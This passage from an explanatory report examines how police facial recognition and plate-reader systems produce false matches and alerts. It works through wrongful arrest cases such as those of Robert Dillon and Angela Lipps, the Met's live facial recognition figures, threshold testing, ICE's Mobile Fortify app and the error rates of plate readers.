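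The software was far more accurate than the participants at every level except the worst. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software may not catch many of its mistakes. However, these participants had no training and little time, and saw only the two faces. An analyst can study a photo for an hour and compare ears and scars.

Training helps, but how much depends on the picture. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts and 50 students compared studio portraits with surveillance stills. The experts were right 94 to 99 percent of the time with the best stills, but only 45 to 54 percent with the worst. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida case described below, professional examiners are wrong about 30 percent of the time on average in simulated face searches.

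Agencies could do better by combining the judgments of several people who review the faces separately. Earlier studies found that combined judgments are significantly more accurate than individual ones, but Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police use this method.

A similarity score may make the reviewer's judgment worse through *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. An officer who reads "93% match" has little way of knowing what the number means. The participants in *Peepers & Pixels* saw no scores, so the experiment doesn't measure this effect. The arrests are consistent with automation bias but can't prove it, since an officer may also accept a false match because the two people look very similar. The ACLU acknowledged in 2024 that it didn't know whether to blame trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases or something else.

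### How a lead loses its warnings

The detective who receives a name often did not run the search. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after someone the police never identified ran a search. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU traced how her name reached three Maryland police departments.

In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photo. The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified the woman as Williams, but not who had run it or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect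 in the first county's case, which made a software match of unknown quality look like a human identification backed by another police investigation.

The detectives compared the pictures themselves and thought the two women looked alike. This was weak confirmation, because the software had selected Williams for that resemblance. They didn't check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts had location tags from Oklahoma. They also didn't investigate a name on a fraudulent check that had no connection to the bank accounts.

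Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants when they checked Williams's identification in June 2021. She waited in jail there for extradition, then was held in jails in two Maryland counties. After prosecutors dropped the last charges in December, the jail released her about halfway across the country from home, without a phone or money. She also lost her job. In April 2026 the ACLU wrote to the three police departments on her behalf, seeking accountability and policy changes.

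### Why a lineup built around a look-alike is weak evidence

A photo lineup normally contains one suspect and five *fillers*, people police know are innocent. The witness doesn't know which photo shows the suspect. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a mistaken witness will usually pick a filler, and police will know the witness was wrong.

This protection largely fails when software has chosen the suspect. A false match looks like the culprit because the software searches for similar faces. Police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who assumes the culprit is in the lineup will then tend to pick the false match.

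The strength of an identification depends on how much more likely the witness is to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

odds of guilt after the pick = odds of guilt before × P(pick if guilty) / P(pick if innocent)

Suppose the detective in the hardware-store burglary thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her suspect is the burglar, and a witness would pick the real burglar 70 percent of the time. If an innocent suspect would resemble the burglar no more than the fillers do, the witness might pick him 10 percent of the time. An identification would then raise the chance that the suspect is guilty from 10 to 44 percent. But if an innocent suspect would closely resemble the burglar, the witness might pick him half the time, and an identification would raise the chance of guilt to only 13 percent. The percentages are invented, but even a sincere and attentive witness can mistake a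 look-alike for the burglar.

In 2023, after the Detroit police department's third known wrongful arrest from a face search, its chief acknowledged that going straight from a search result to a lineup could taint the lineup by showing the witness the person who looks most like the suspect. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

A lineup would be more useful if the detective first had evidence against the suspect that didn't depend on his face, such as a phone record that put him near the store.

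### Robert Dillon, 300 miles from the scene

The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, Florida, shows how much evidence against a face match an investigator can collect and still pursue the suspect. Most of the account below comes from the ACLU's complaint on Dillon's behalf, so the defendants may dispute it.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer watched the security video the next day and photographed the computer screen with a cell phone. The ACLU believes that these photos, which showed a shadowed face turned partly away, were used for the facial recognition search. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search and emailed the lead investigator that it had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the ACLU, the sergeant apparently did not warn in the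 email that the match was only a lead, or mention how many other candidates the search had returned.

The investigator called Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar that ran from his hairline to his nose. The investigator told him he was convinced it was Dillon. He didn't check the video for the scar, and the ACLU believes he never asked McDonald's for records of the suspect's order, which was apparently placed through an app or website.

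He did ask for two other checks. He requested plate-reader records for Dillon's two vehicles, and an analyst found no reads of either in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. This was evidence in Dillon's favor, though it didn't prove he had stayed home, because he could have borrowed a car or avoided the cameras.

The other check was a lineup. The restaurant's manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure." She had been busy during the incident and hadn't followed the man's conversation with the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. For Dillon to be that customer, he would have had to regularly drive over 300 miles to eat at that McDonald's. The investigator could have looked for the man in older video from the restaurant, which might also have provided a better picture of the man. The police never showed the girl any photos.

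A judge normally decides whether to issue a warrant from what the investigator writes. This application contained the "93% match" and the manager's identification, which looked like two separate pieces of evidence. It left out:

- the plate-reader results
- the manager's statement that the man was a regular, and Dillon's distance from the restaurant
- Dillon's denial and his scar
- the poor quality of the pictures

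The judge signed the warrant in August 2024, after the case file had gone more than six months without a new entry. A sheriff's deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home later that month and told him that it was "all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in custody. He paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck for bail, then paid a lawyer several thousand dollars. He couldn't work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after his arrest, but it took him almost a year to get the arrest removed from his record.

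Dillon sued in June 2026. His amended complaint, filed in July, names the city of Jacksonville Beach, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers, but no longer the Pinellas County sheriff. The most serious failure he alleges is that the investigator applied for the warrant without telling the judge about known reasons to doubt the match.

### Angela Lipps, jailed for a fraud in North Dakota

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A woman had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks there. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, searched Clearview's database of web photos with the picture on a fake ID and found Lipps's social media photo, according to her lawsuit (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft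 after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

Searching with the photo from a fake ID is risky, however sharp the photo is, because a forger can use a picture of somebody else. Even a correct match might not identify the person at the bank counter. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that she and the woman on the bank video differ in build, facial features and tattoos.

West Fargo sent the lead to Fargo, where a detective compared the bank video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's license photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). He wrote in court papers that she appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle, PPC Land reported, and nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. The county prosecutor's office asked for a warrant, and a judge agreed there was probable cause, the level of evidence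 American law requires for an arrest.

US Marshals arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting a neighbor's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, and police didn't interview her properly until December 19, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. A North Dakota court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She was released on December 24, after 163 days in custody.

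The search doesn't account for all of that time. She acknowledges in her lawsuit that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. According to FindLaw, her attempt to contest extradition also lengthened the wait, and the involvement of a prosecutor and judge makes it harder to establish who is liable. But she wouldn't have faced extradition without the Fargo warrant, and the bank records that cleared her existed before the arrest.

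Lipps lost her home, her car and other belongings while she was in jail. MPR News (2026) reported that Fargo police first defended their safeguards before the chief admitted mistakes in March 2026. The dismissal left prosecutors free to charge her again. In a later statement quoted by A&E, police conceded that the original investigation "could have been more complete" but did not rule out new charges.

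She sued the city and the detective in September 2026 for $10 million. Fargo has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

The first failure in Lipps's case was that the detective treated his own comparison of the faces as confirmation and didn't establish where she had been. After the case became public, Fargo issued temporary rules that require a commander's approval for each search and allow only state or federal agencies to run it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). State analysts might give better leads. When Fargo eventually sent them the surveillance images, they returned other possible suspects, Particle.news reported. But none of the five temporary rules that Prairie Public lists covers what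 a detective should check before requesting a warrant.

### Other known cases

The same shortcuts appear in most of the other cases that the ACLU has collected:

| Person | Police and date of arrest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, February 2019 | An officer who had seen the suspect thought the match looked right. Police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results. Parks spent 10 days in jail. |
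| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | A witness picked him from a lineup. His arms were covered in tattoos, a visible difference from the suspect. He spent three days in custody. |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia police, on a Louisiana warrant, November 2022 | Police relied on a Clearview match alone. Reid had never been to Louisiana and spent nearly a week in jail. |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | A witness to a carjacking picked her from a lineup. She was eight months pregnant. A prosecutor dropped the case a month later. |
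| Trevis Williams | New York City, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida; charges dropped May 2026 | Police used a lineup and extradited him from North Carolina. He spent nearly three months in jail. |

The ACLU also lists Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis, Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, Jason Killinger in Reno, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix and Beau Burgess in Orlando.

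In several of these cases, investigators should have doubted the match because the suspect lived far from the crime. A national gallery contains many people who live far away, and a few of them will look like the culprit. If the best candidate lives hundreds of miles away and has no known link to the area, the resemblance may well be a coincidence. Police can often check this easily with work schedules, bank records or a phone call, provided that they take the results seriously.

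### Why nobody knows how many arrests there have been

Published counts of these arrests vary widely. The ACLU knew of at least seven American cases in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth victim. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen in June 2026. The ACLU listed 14 cases in April 2026 and 15 in July, after the press reported Richardson's arrest.

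The counts differ partly because arrests can take years to become public, so a count can grow without any new arrests. Kimberlee Williams and Gatlin were both arrested in 2021, but Gatlin's arrest became public in 2025 and Williams's in 2026.

The totals also depend on which cases each list includes. The ACLU's list omits LaDonna Crutchfield, whom Detroit police arrested over a shooting and released hours later. She alleges that a face search wrongly identified her, according to Michigan Public (2025). The list also omits Kylese Perryman, even though the ACLU of Minnesota sued over his arrest, and Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., who made similar allegations against Houston police. Adding these three would bring the total to at least 18. The American counts also leave out cases in other countries, such as that of Alvi Choudhury, whom police in England wrongly arrested after a face search.

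The true number is probably higher. Police don't always disclose that they used a face search, and the ACLU says they hid it from the court in Kimberlee Williams's case. A person who doesn't know about the search can't attribute the arrest to it, and someone who spends one night in jail may prefer to forget the matter rather than sue. In a 2015 Jacksonville drug case, Willie Allen Lynch insisted that the search had returned the wrong man but couldn't get enough information about the software to challenge it.

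Yu and Wessler write that most of the 14 people on the ACLU's list are Black, which means at least eight. The share has fallen since 2024, when the ACLU reported that nearly everyone in the seven cases was Black. Higher false match rates for Black people, galleries that contain more of their photos, or more frequent police searches for them could each explain part of the pattern. The list is too small and incomplete to separate these causes or to give a reliable estimate of the true share.

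The rate per search is even less certain. Dividing the 15 known arrests by the 2 million police searches that Clearview alone reported by mid-2024 gives fewer than one per 130,000 searches. But the 15 cases are a minimum, and they involve several vendors and cover more than seven years. Many searches also produce no lead, so they put no one at risk of arrest. It would be more useful to know what share of arrests following a face match turned out to be wrong, but there is no public count of arrests that followed a match.

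### Is a match "only a lead"?

Police usually respond to these cases by blaming the investigation. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, whose system Florida police use, told ABC News for *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that its training is clear and that results are "never 'matches.'" It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause based solely on a search result. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose own office had reported the "93% match," said he would probably kick an officer who did that out of his office, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

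Merino and colleagues also argue that critics who treat the software as the single point of failure misunderstand how police are meant to use it. The cases partly support this. Investigators could have cleared Lipps with her bank records, and they had good reasons to doubt the match with Dillon. Witnesses also pick innocent people from lineups when police use no software, and nobody has measured whether a face search makes a wrongful arrest more or less likely than the methods it replaces.

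But the warnings were already in place and did not prevent the arrests. In September 2019, Detroit adopted a policy that a search result was only a lead and required further investigation. Its officers arrested Robert Williams four months later and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule for more than two years before Dillon's arrest. The Louisiana agency that sought Reid's arrest had acknowledged in its contract with Clearview that officers must verify the results.

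Such rules often tell officers to investigate further but don't define what counts as doing so. The Jacksonville Beach policy requires the department to make its "own identity determination." An officer could reasonably think a lineup satisfies this, even though it mostly repeats the software's judgment. The police reply also leaves out the software's part in choosing the suspect. Nothing else connected Dillon to Jacksonville Beach or Lipps to Fargo, so without the searches neither would have needed a careful detective to clear them.

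Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup. That rule would have stopped the warrant for Robert Williams. It would not, by itself, have covered Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, because the detectives skipped the lineup and judged the match themselves.

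## Live facial recognition in public places and on officers' phones

An officer who gets a live facial recognition alert has to decide what to do before the person walks away, while a detective can spend weeks checking a name from a retrospective search. A live system also scans the face of everyone who passes the camera, and police are looking for almost none of them. Most of the public evidence comes from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which publishes a record of every deployment.

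### From the watchlist to the stop

Suppose police have a warrant for the hardware-store burglar but can't find him. They add his custody photo to the watchlist, and the software converts it into a vector, as it does with gallery photos.

The Met uses the system to look for people wanted by police or the courts. It also looks for offenders, such as sex offenders and stalkers, who may be breaking court-imposed conditions, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Someone on the watchlist may therefore be free to walk down the street, as long as they are obeying their conditions. The force's policy also allows deployments at places where missing people may be, at events, at critical infrastructure, and where police have intelligence about a particular person's location, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which records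 this year's deployments up to October 16. The watchlists for those deployments held between about 15,000 and 19,000 images. They were nearly the same size on suburban high streets as at Oxford Circus, which suggests that the Met uses much the same list across the city.

Officers then aim cameras at a stretch of pavement called the zone of recognition. The Met originally mounted the cameras on vans. In October 2025 it began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture. Staff could watch these feeds remotely but switched the cameras on only when officers were nearby, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

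As people walk through the zone, the software finds their faces in the video and compares each one with the watchlist. It has to do this within seconds, so it skips some frames and ignores faces that are too small or turned too far away. If the best match reaches the threshold, officers get an alert with that one candidate instead of a list. They compare the two faces and decide whether to stop the person. A stop can end in an arrest, a check on court conditions or an apology.

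The Met says it immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of people who pass the camera but aren't wanted. This limits what police could later learn about them, though the system still has to scan their faces first.

### Why a tiny error rate can still produce many wrong alerts

Suppose 50,000 people pass the camera in a day, and 25 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 80 percent of those 25, giving 20 correct alerts. It also raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 of the other 49,975 people, or about five. Officers get about 25 alerts, and about a fifth of them are wrong.

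The error rate sounds excellent to a passer-by, who has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alert. An officer looking at an alert faces a different question, because the person on the screen has a one in five chance of being a stranger to the watchlist. In general:

share of alerts that are false = false alerts / (false alerts + correct alerts)

The number of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people happen to walk by, which the software can't control. If everything else in the example stays the same, the results change like this:

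| Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 5 | 2% |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The last row resembles a real trial. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system, at a cost of £320,000. The rate of false alerts per face was 50 times lower than in the example. The only alert was false, but a single alert is weak evidence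 of what a longer trial would find.

### What the Met's figures show

The Met scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests following live deployments, according to its latest annual report. It counted ten false alerts, about one per 300,000 faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them.

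The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts in 2025, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 percent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. Together, these figures imply about 2,100 alerts in 2025.

The 2026 record is more detailed. Its rows add up to 295 deployments between January 6 and October 16, about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests. The totals are approximate because the Met estimates the number of faces and a few rows contain mistakes. The busiest deployments were on August 30 and 31, the weekend of the Notting Hill Carnival, when cameras at four locations produced 221 alerts and led to 129 arrests.

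The Met confirmed 17 alerts as false, or about one in 270,000 faces scanned and one in 170 alerts. The rates differ because the system produced only one alert for every 1,600 or so faces. A police force that wants to reassure the public will naturally quote the rate per face. The rate per alert, which is also low here, is more useful for judging how far an officer should trust an alert.

The actual rate may be somewhat worse, because the record lists about 50 more alerts as true but "unconfirmed." If all of these were false, about one in 43 alerts would be wrong. Even that is far better than in the worked example, mainly because the Met's false alert rate per face is so low.

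About half of the alerts led to an arrest. At one deployment in Uxbridge, in west London, 14 alerts led to two arrests. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch objected to the annual report, saying that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Alerts that don't lead to an arrest aren't necessarily software errors, because the watchlist includes people whom police only want to check are complying with their conditions. A correct alert can therefore lead police to question someone who has done nothing wrong that day.

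Other forces report similar accuracy on smaller numbers. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all of them correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

The Met is expanding its use of live facial recognition. During the six-month Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to put fixed cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

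### Who gets the false alerts

The annual report recorded false alerts for ten people, eight of whom were Black. The Met responded that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The sample is small, but a calculation casts doubt on the second claim. If each false alert were equally likely to fall on anyone who passes, and half of the passers-by were Black, there would be about a 5.5 percent chance that at least eight of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people. That is just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. If 40 percent were Black, the chance would be only 1.2 percent. Roughly one in seven Londoners is Black. The share is probably higher where the Met uses its cameras, since more than half of the deployments examined in a report by a Green Party politician were in areas with more Black residents than average,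 according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Still, around half of the passers-by would have to be Black for the Met's statement to hold on this test.

This doesn't show that the algorithm is at fault, because a watchlist with many Black people on it could produce the same pattern, just as an unbalanced mugshot gallery can. The cause makes little difference to the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified near London Bridge in February 2024, called the stop "intimidating" and "aggressive." The 2026 record doesn't give anyone's ethnicity, so it doesn't show whether the imbalance has continued.

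A false alert can also affect the person on the watchlist, because police may record that person as having been somewhere they weren't.

### How the threshold was tested

The Met set a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment in the 2026 record. The best independent evidence for that choice is *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the National Physical Laboratory's test of the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use.

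In the summer of 2022, the laboratory sent volunteers through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The volunteers wore barcoded badges, which staff scanned at each pass to record who had walked by and when. The laboratory later ran the video through the software, first comparing it with about 178,000 custody photos of other people to count false alerts, then adding the volunteers' own photos to see how often the software found them. Each test covered about 4,000 passes.

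| Threshold | Listed volunteers found | False alerts in about 4,000 passes | Asian, Black and white volunteers with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 46 | 8, 22, 3 |

Black volunteers made 29 percent of the passes, but at a threshold of 0.56 they were two-thirds of the people with a false alert. The imbalance was statistically significant at 0.56 and 0.58 but not at 0.60 or above. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of at least 0.60, NEC's default, where possible. But only six people had false alerts at 0.60, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence of equal treatment.

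The test produced no false alerts at 0.64, but it was too small to rule out a low rate. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which for 4,000 passes is about one in 1,300. The Met's watchlists are roughly a tenth the size of the one in the test, and false alerts fall roughly in proportion to list size, so for the Met's lists the test could rule out only rates above about one in 13,000 faces. Even this limit is optimistic, because the same volunteers passed repeatedly and their passes weren't really independent. The Met's record of millions of faces is much stronger evidence that false alerts are rare at 0.64.

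The laboratory's results are more useful for estimating what would happen if the Met loosened the threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, the test rate scaled to a watchlist of 18,500 is about one false alert per 3,850 faces. Over the 4.6 million faces in the 2026 record, this would have produced about 1,200 false alerts instead of 17, and only about 200 more correct alerts. These are rough estimates from a handful of volunteers, but they strongly support the stricter setting.

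The drawback is that the software misses some listed people. If it found 79 percent of those on the street, as it did in the test, it missed around 750 in the 2026 deployments. The number could be higher, since the laboratory asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones. Crowds also hid shorter people from the cameras. On the busiest day of the test, at a threshold of 0.60, the software found 91 percent of volunteers taller than 170 centimeters but 77 percent of shorter ones. In Cardiff, heat broke the cameras, and their hastily installed replacement recognized far fewer people until the laboratory adjusted the settings for faces that appeared smaller and were turned further from the camera.

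Thresholds from one product don't carry over to another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same 2022 video to test a rival company's software, which scores faces on a different scale. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, Corsight's software found 89 percent of the volunteers it was looking for and, with a watchlist of 18,000, raised about one false alert per 5,700 people. At 61 and above there were no false alerts. At 50, which the laboratory judged not equitable, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and at least one group had a false alert rate above one in 1,000, the limit that British police guidance suggests for most situations.

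Essex Police had earlier paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's *National Physical Laboratory* topic page. The same software's error rates can be fairly even or very uneven across demographic groups, depending on the similarity score police require for a match, as with retrospective searches of the Police National Database.

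### New Orleans and its private cameras

The best-known American use of live facial recognition relied on cameras the police didn't own. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit in New Orleans, ran a network that included more than 200 cameras with facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the network had been scanning for people on a watchlist since early 2023 and sending alerts to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests.

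A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, with trained examiners at a state center reviewing the images. Automatic alerts about everyone on a private group's watchlist bypassed that procedure. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance.

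The New Orleans arrangement shows why it matters who runs the cameras. The Met sets its own match threshold, decides whom to put on its watchlist and publishes its false alerts. In New Orleans, a private group controlled much of the process, and the arrest count doesn't show how often the alerts were wrong without the number of faces scanned and the number of false alerts.

### Face scans on officers' phones

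An officer can also photograph one person with a phone and search for their face on the spot. British police call this operator-initiated facial recognition. It resembles a retrospective search, except that the officer takes the probe image and the person is still there when the result comes back.

In Mansfield's test, every search with a phone photo ranked the right person first in a gallery of about 178,000 photos. But every volunteer was in the gallery, and the software returned the closest faces however low they scored. In five searches, the correct match scored lower than the highest-scoring match between strangers, usually because reflections in the person's glasses hid part of the face. An officer who saw only the scores could have trouble telling such a match from a false one. According to its undated *Live Facial Recognition* page, the Metropolitan Police does not use phone searches.

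American immigration officers use facial recognition apps on their phones. ICE began using one called Mobile Fortify on May 20, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Leaked emails revealed the app the next month, and a government inventory later named NEC as the vendor, according to the *Mobile Fortify* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. NEC also makes the Met's software, but the London results don't necessarily apply to the app, which searches much larger databases with photos that officers take in uncontrolled conditions.

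Those databases hold the more than 1.2 billion government face images described earlier. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* previously put the total at 200 million and reported that the app can also read fingerprints through the phone's camera. Officers have scanned suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters, Bloomberg Government reported.

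The best-documented error happened in Oregon around October 2025. Officers scanned a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different wrong names, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. An agent testified that he "didn't know" which name was correct, according to The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent*. Officers detained her anyway, citing the "possible match," her use of Spanish and her presence among people they suspected of being noncitizens.

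The officers got two different names for the same woman, so they should have known that at least one result was wrong. Officers scan most people only once and so get no such warning. We also can't tell from one case how often the app fails, and there is no public test of its accuracy comparable with Mansfield's.

The consequences of an error depend on how much weight officers give the result. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, 404 Media reported. Officers can rely on a match even when other evidence contradicts it, according to a coalition letter described in CADE Project's *Coalition warns DHS that ICE's Mobile Fortify facial recognition app poses serious civil liberties risks*. American police departments, by contrast, say they treat a match as "only a lead." ICE's claim is hard to defend because a face match can at best identify a person's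 file, and if the file is out of date, even a correct match could give the wrong immigration status.

ICE gives people no way to refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens, according to an internal privacy analysis cited by EPIC (2025), a privacy group that led a coalition calling for an end to the scans. London's Metropolitan Police, by contrast, says it immediately deletes the data of passers-by who aren't wanted.

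Illinois and Chicago challenged the app in a federal lawsuit in January 2026, alleging that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. The Lawyers' Committee's *Mobile Fortify FOIA case* describes a separate case over public records. Winning the records case would make documents public but would not stop the scans.

The government has also made a version of the app for local police. It reportedly shows officers an instruction to release the person or contact ICE, rather than detailed information about the person, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026). The app is no longer in Google's app store, and it isn't clear whether any police department uses it. An officer who saw only that instruction would have even less chance than the agent in Oregon to notice a wrong name.

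## How plate readers raise alerts and why innocent drivers are stopped

After a plate-reader alert, as after a live facial recognition alert, an officer has little time to decide whether to stop someone. The plate alert should be easier to check, because reading a license plate is easier than comparing strangers' faces. Police still stop innocent drivers, sometimes at gunpoint, because no one reads the plate carefully before the stop or because the hot list is wrong.

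### From the camera to the stop

Suppose the white van from the hardware-store burglary, now on a hot list, passes a reader. The camera takes several photos, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the technology. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, says some readers take both an infrared and a color photo and add the time, date and GPS position.

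The software finds the plate in the photo and reads its characters. It must also identify the state that issued the plate, since two states can use the same combination. Flock Safety advertises that its software identifies the state as well as the vehicle's body type and appearance. These details help officers find the vehicle in traffic and can also show them that an alert is wrong.

In San Mateo County, California, plate readers immediately send each record to a cloud database, which compares it with the hot lists and can alert officers or dispatchers to a match, according to the county's Civil Grand Jury. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that if the software is only 80 percent sure of one character on a plate, the system stores the photo but doesn't alert police. He gave 80 percent as an example and didn't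 say what the actual threshold is.

The FBI's hot lists come from its National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database to which police across the country report stolen cars and plates. In Los Angeles, entries that city police make by hand expire after three days, but the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically, according to a report by the police commission's inspector general, *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (Barragan, 2026). An alert in a Los Angeles patrol car doesn't immediately show why the plate is listed, so officers have to look that up.

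Before stopping anyone, officers should check that the car's plate matches the listed one and is still wanted. The International Association of Chiefs of Police recommended both checks in a 2010 model policy, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014). If officers think the car is stolen, they often make a *high-risk stop*, in which they call for backup, draw their guns and order the occupants out.

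### Why a third of alerts can be wrong

Suppose the town's readers make 10,000 reads a day, and 10 of the cars are on the hot list. The readers catch 95 percent of those, an average of 9.5 correct alerts a day. They also raise one false alert per 2,000 reads, or about five a day. About a third of the alerts are therefore wrong, even though 99.95 percent of reads cause no false alert.

As with live facial recognition, a larger share of alerts are wrong when fewer listed cars pass. If only two passed, more than 70 percent of alerts would be wrong.

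False alerts are much rarer than misreads, because a misread causes an alert only if the wrong number happens to be on a list:

false alerts = reads × misread rate × chance that a misread number is on the hot list

If the readers scan 10,000 plates a day and misread 7 percent of them, they make 700 mistakes. If five of those mistakes cause false alerts, about one misread in 140 matches a number on the hot list. A longer hot list makes such matches more likely, just as a larger gallery produces more false face matches.

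### What police have measured

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts that Flock cameras raised in 2023 and 2024 about stolen or felony vehicles. The department said the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent. Carscoops (2026) reported that the cameras confused similar characters, took blurry photos and repeatedly flagged one driver because they read a 9 as an 8.

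Flock blamed older hardware and cameras mounted higher and farther away than it recommends, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Fairly good cameras could also produce a figure like this in a town with few stolen cars, as the example shows. But Roseville's cameras missed wanted cars too, which a low number of stolen cars can't explain.

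Flock has claimed at various times that its system is 93 to 99 percent accurate. Even at 99 percent, 20 billion reads a month would include 200 million misreads, though Langley is right that this isn't the rate that matters, since most misreads never cause an alert. He says officers doubt fewer than one alert in a million, which is very hard to reconcile with Roseville. The cameras may have improved since 2024, but Langley didn't explain how Flock counts doubtful alerts, and officers who ignore a wrong alert may not report it.

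Even cameras that read every plate correctly would raise some false alerts, as figures from Los Angeles show. Barragan reviewed alerts from August and September 2025 from cameras inside police cars. These cameras come from another company, Axon. Officers recovered 337 stolen cars. In another 161 alerts, they confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car was not stolen. That is about one such alert for every two cars recovered.

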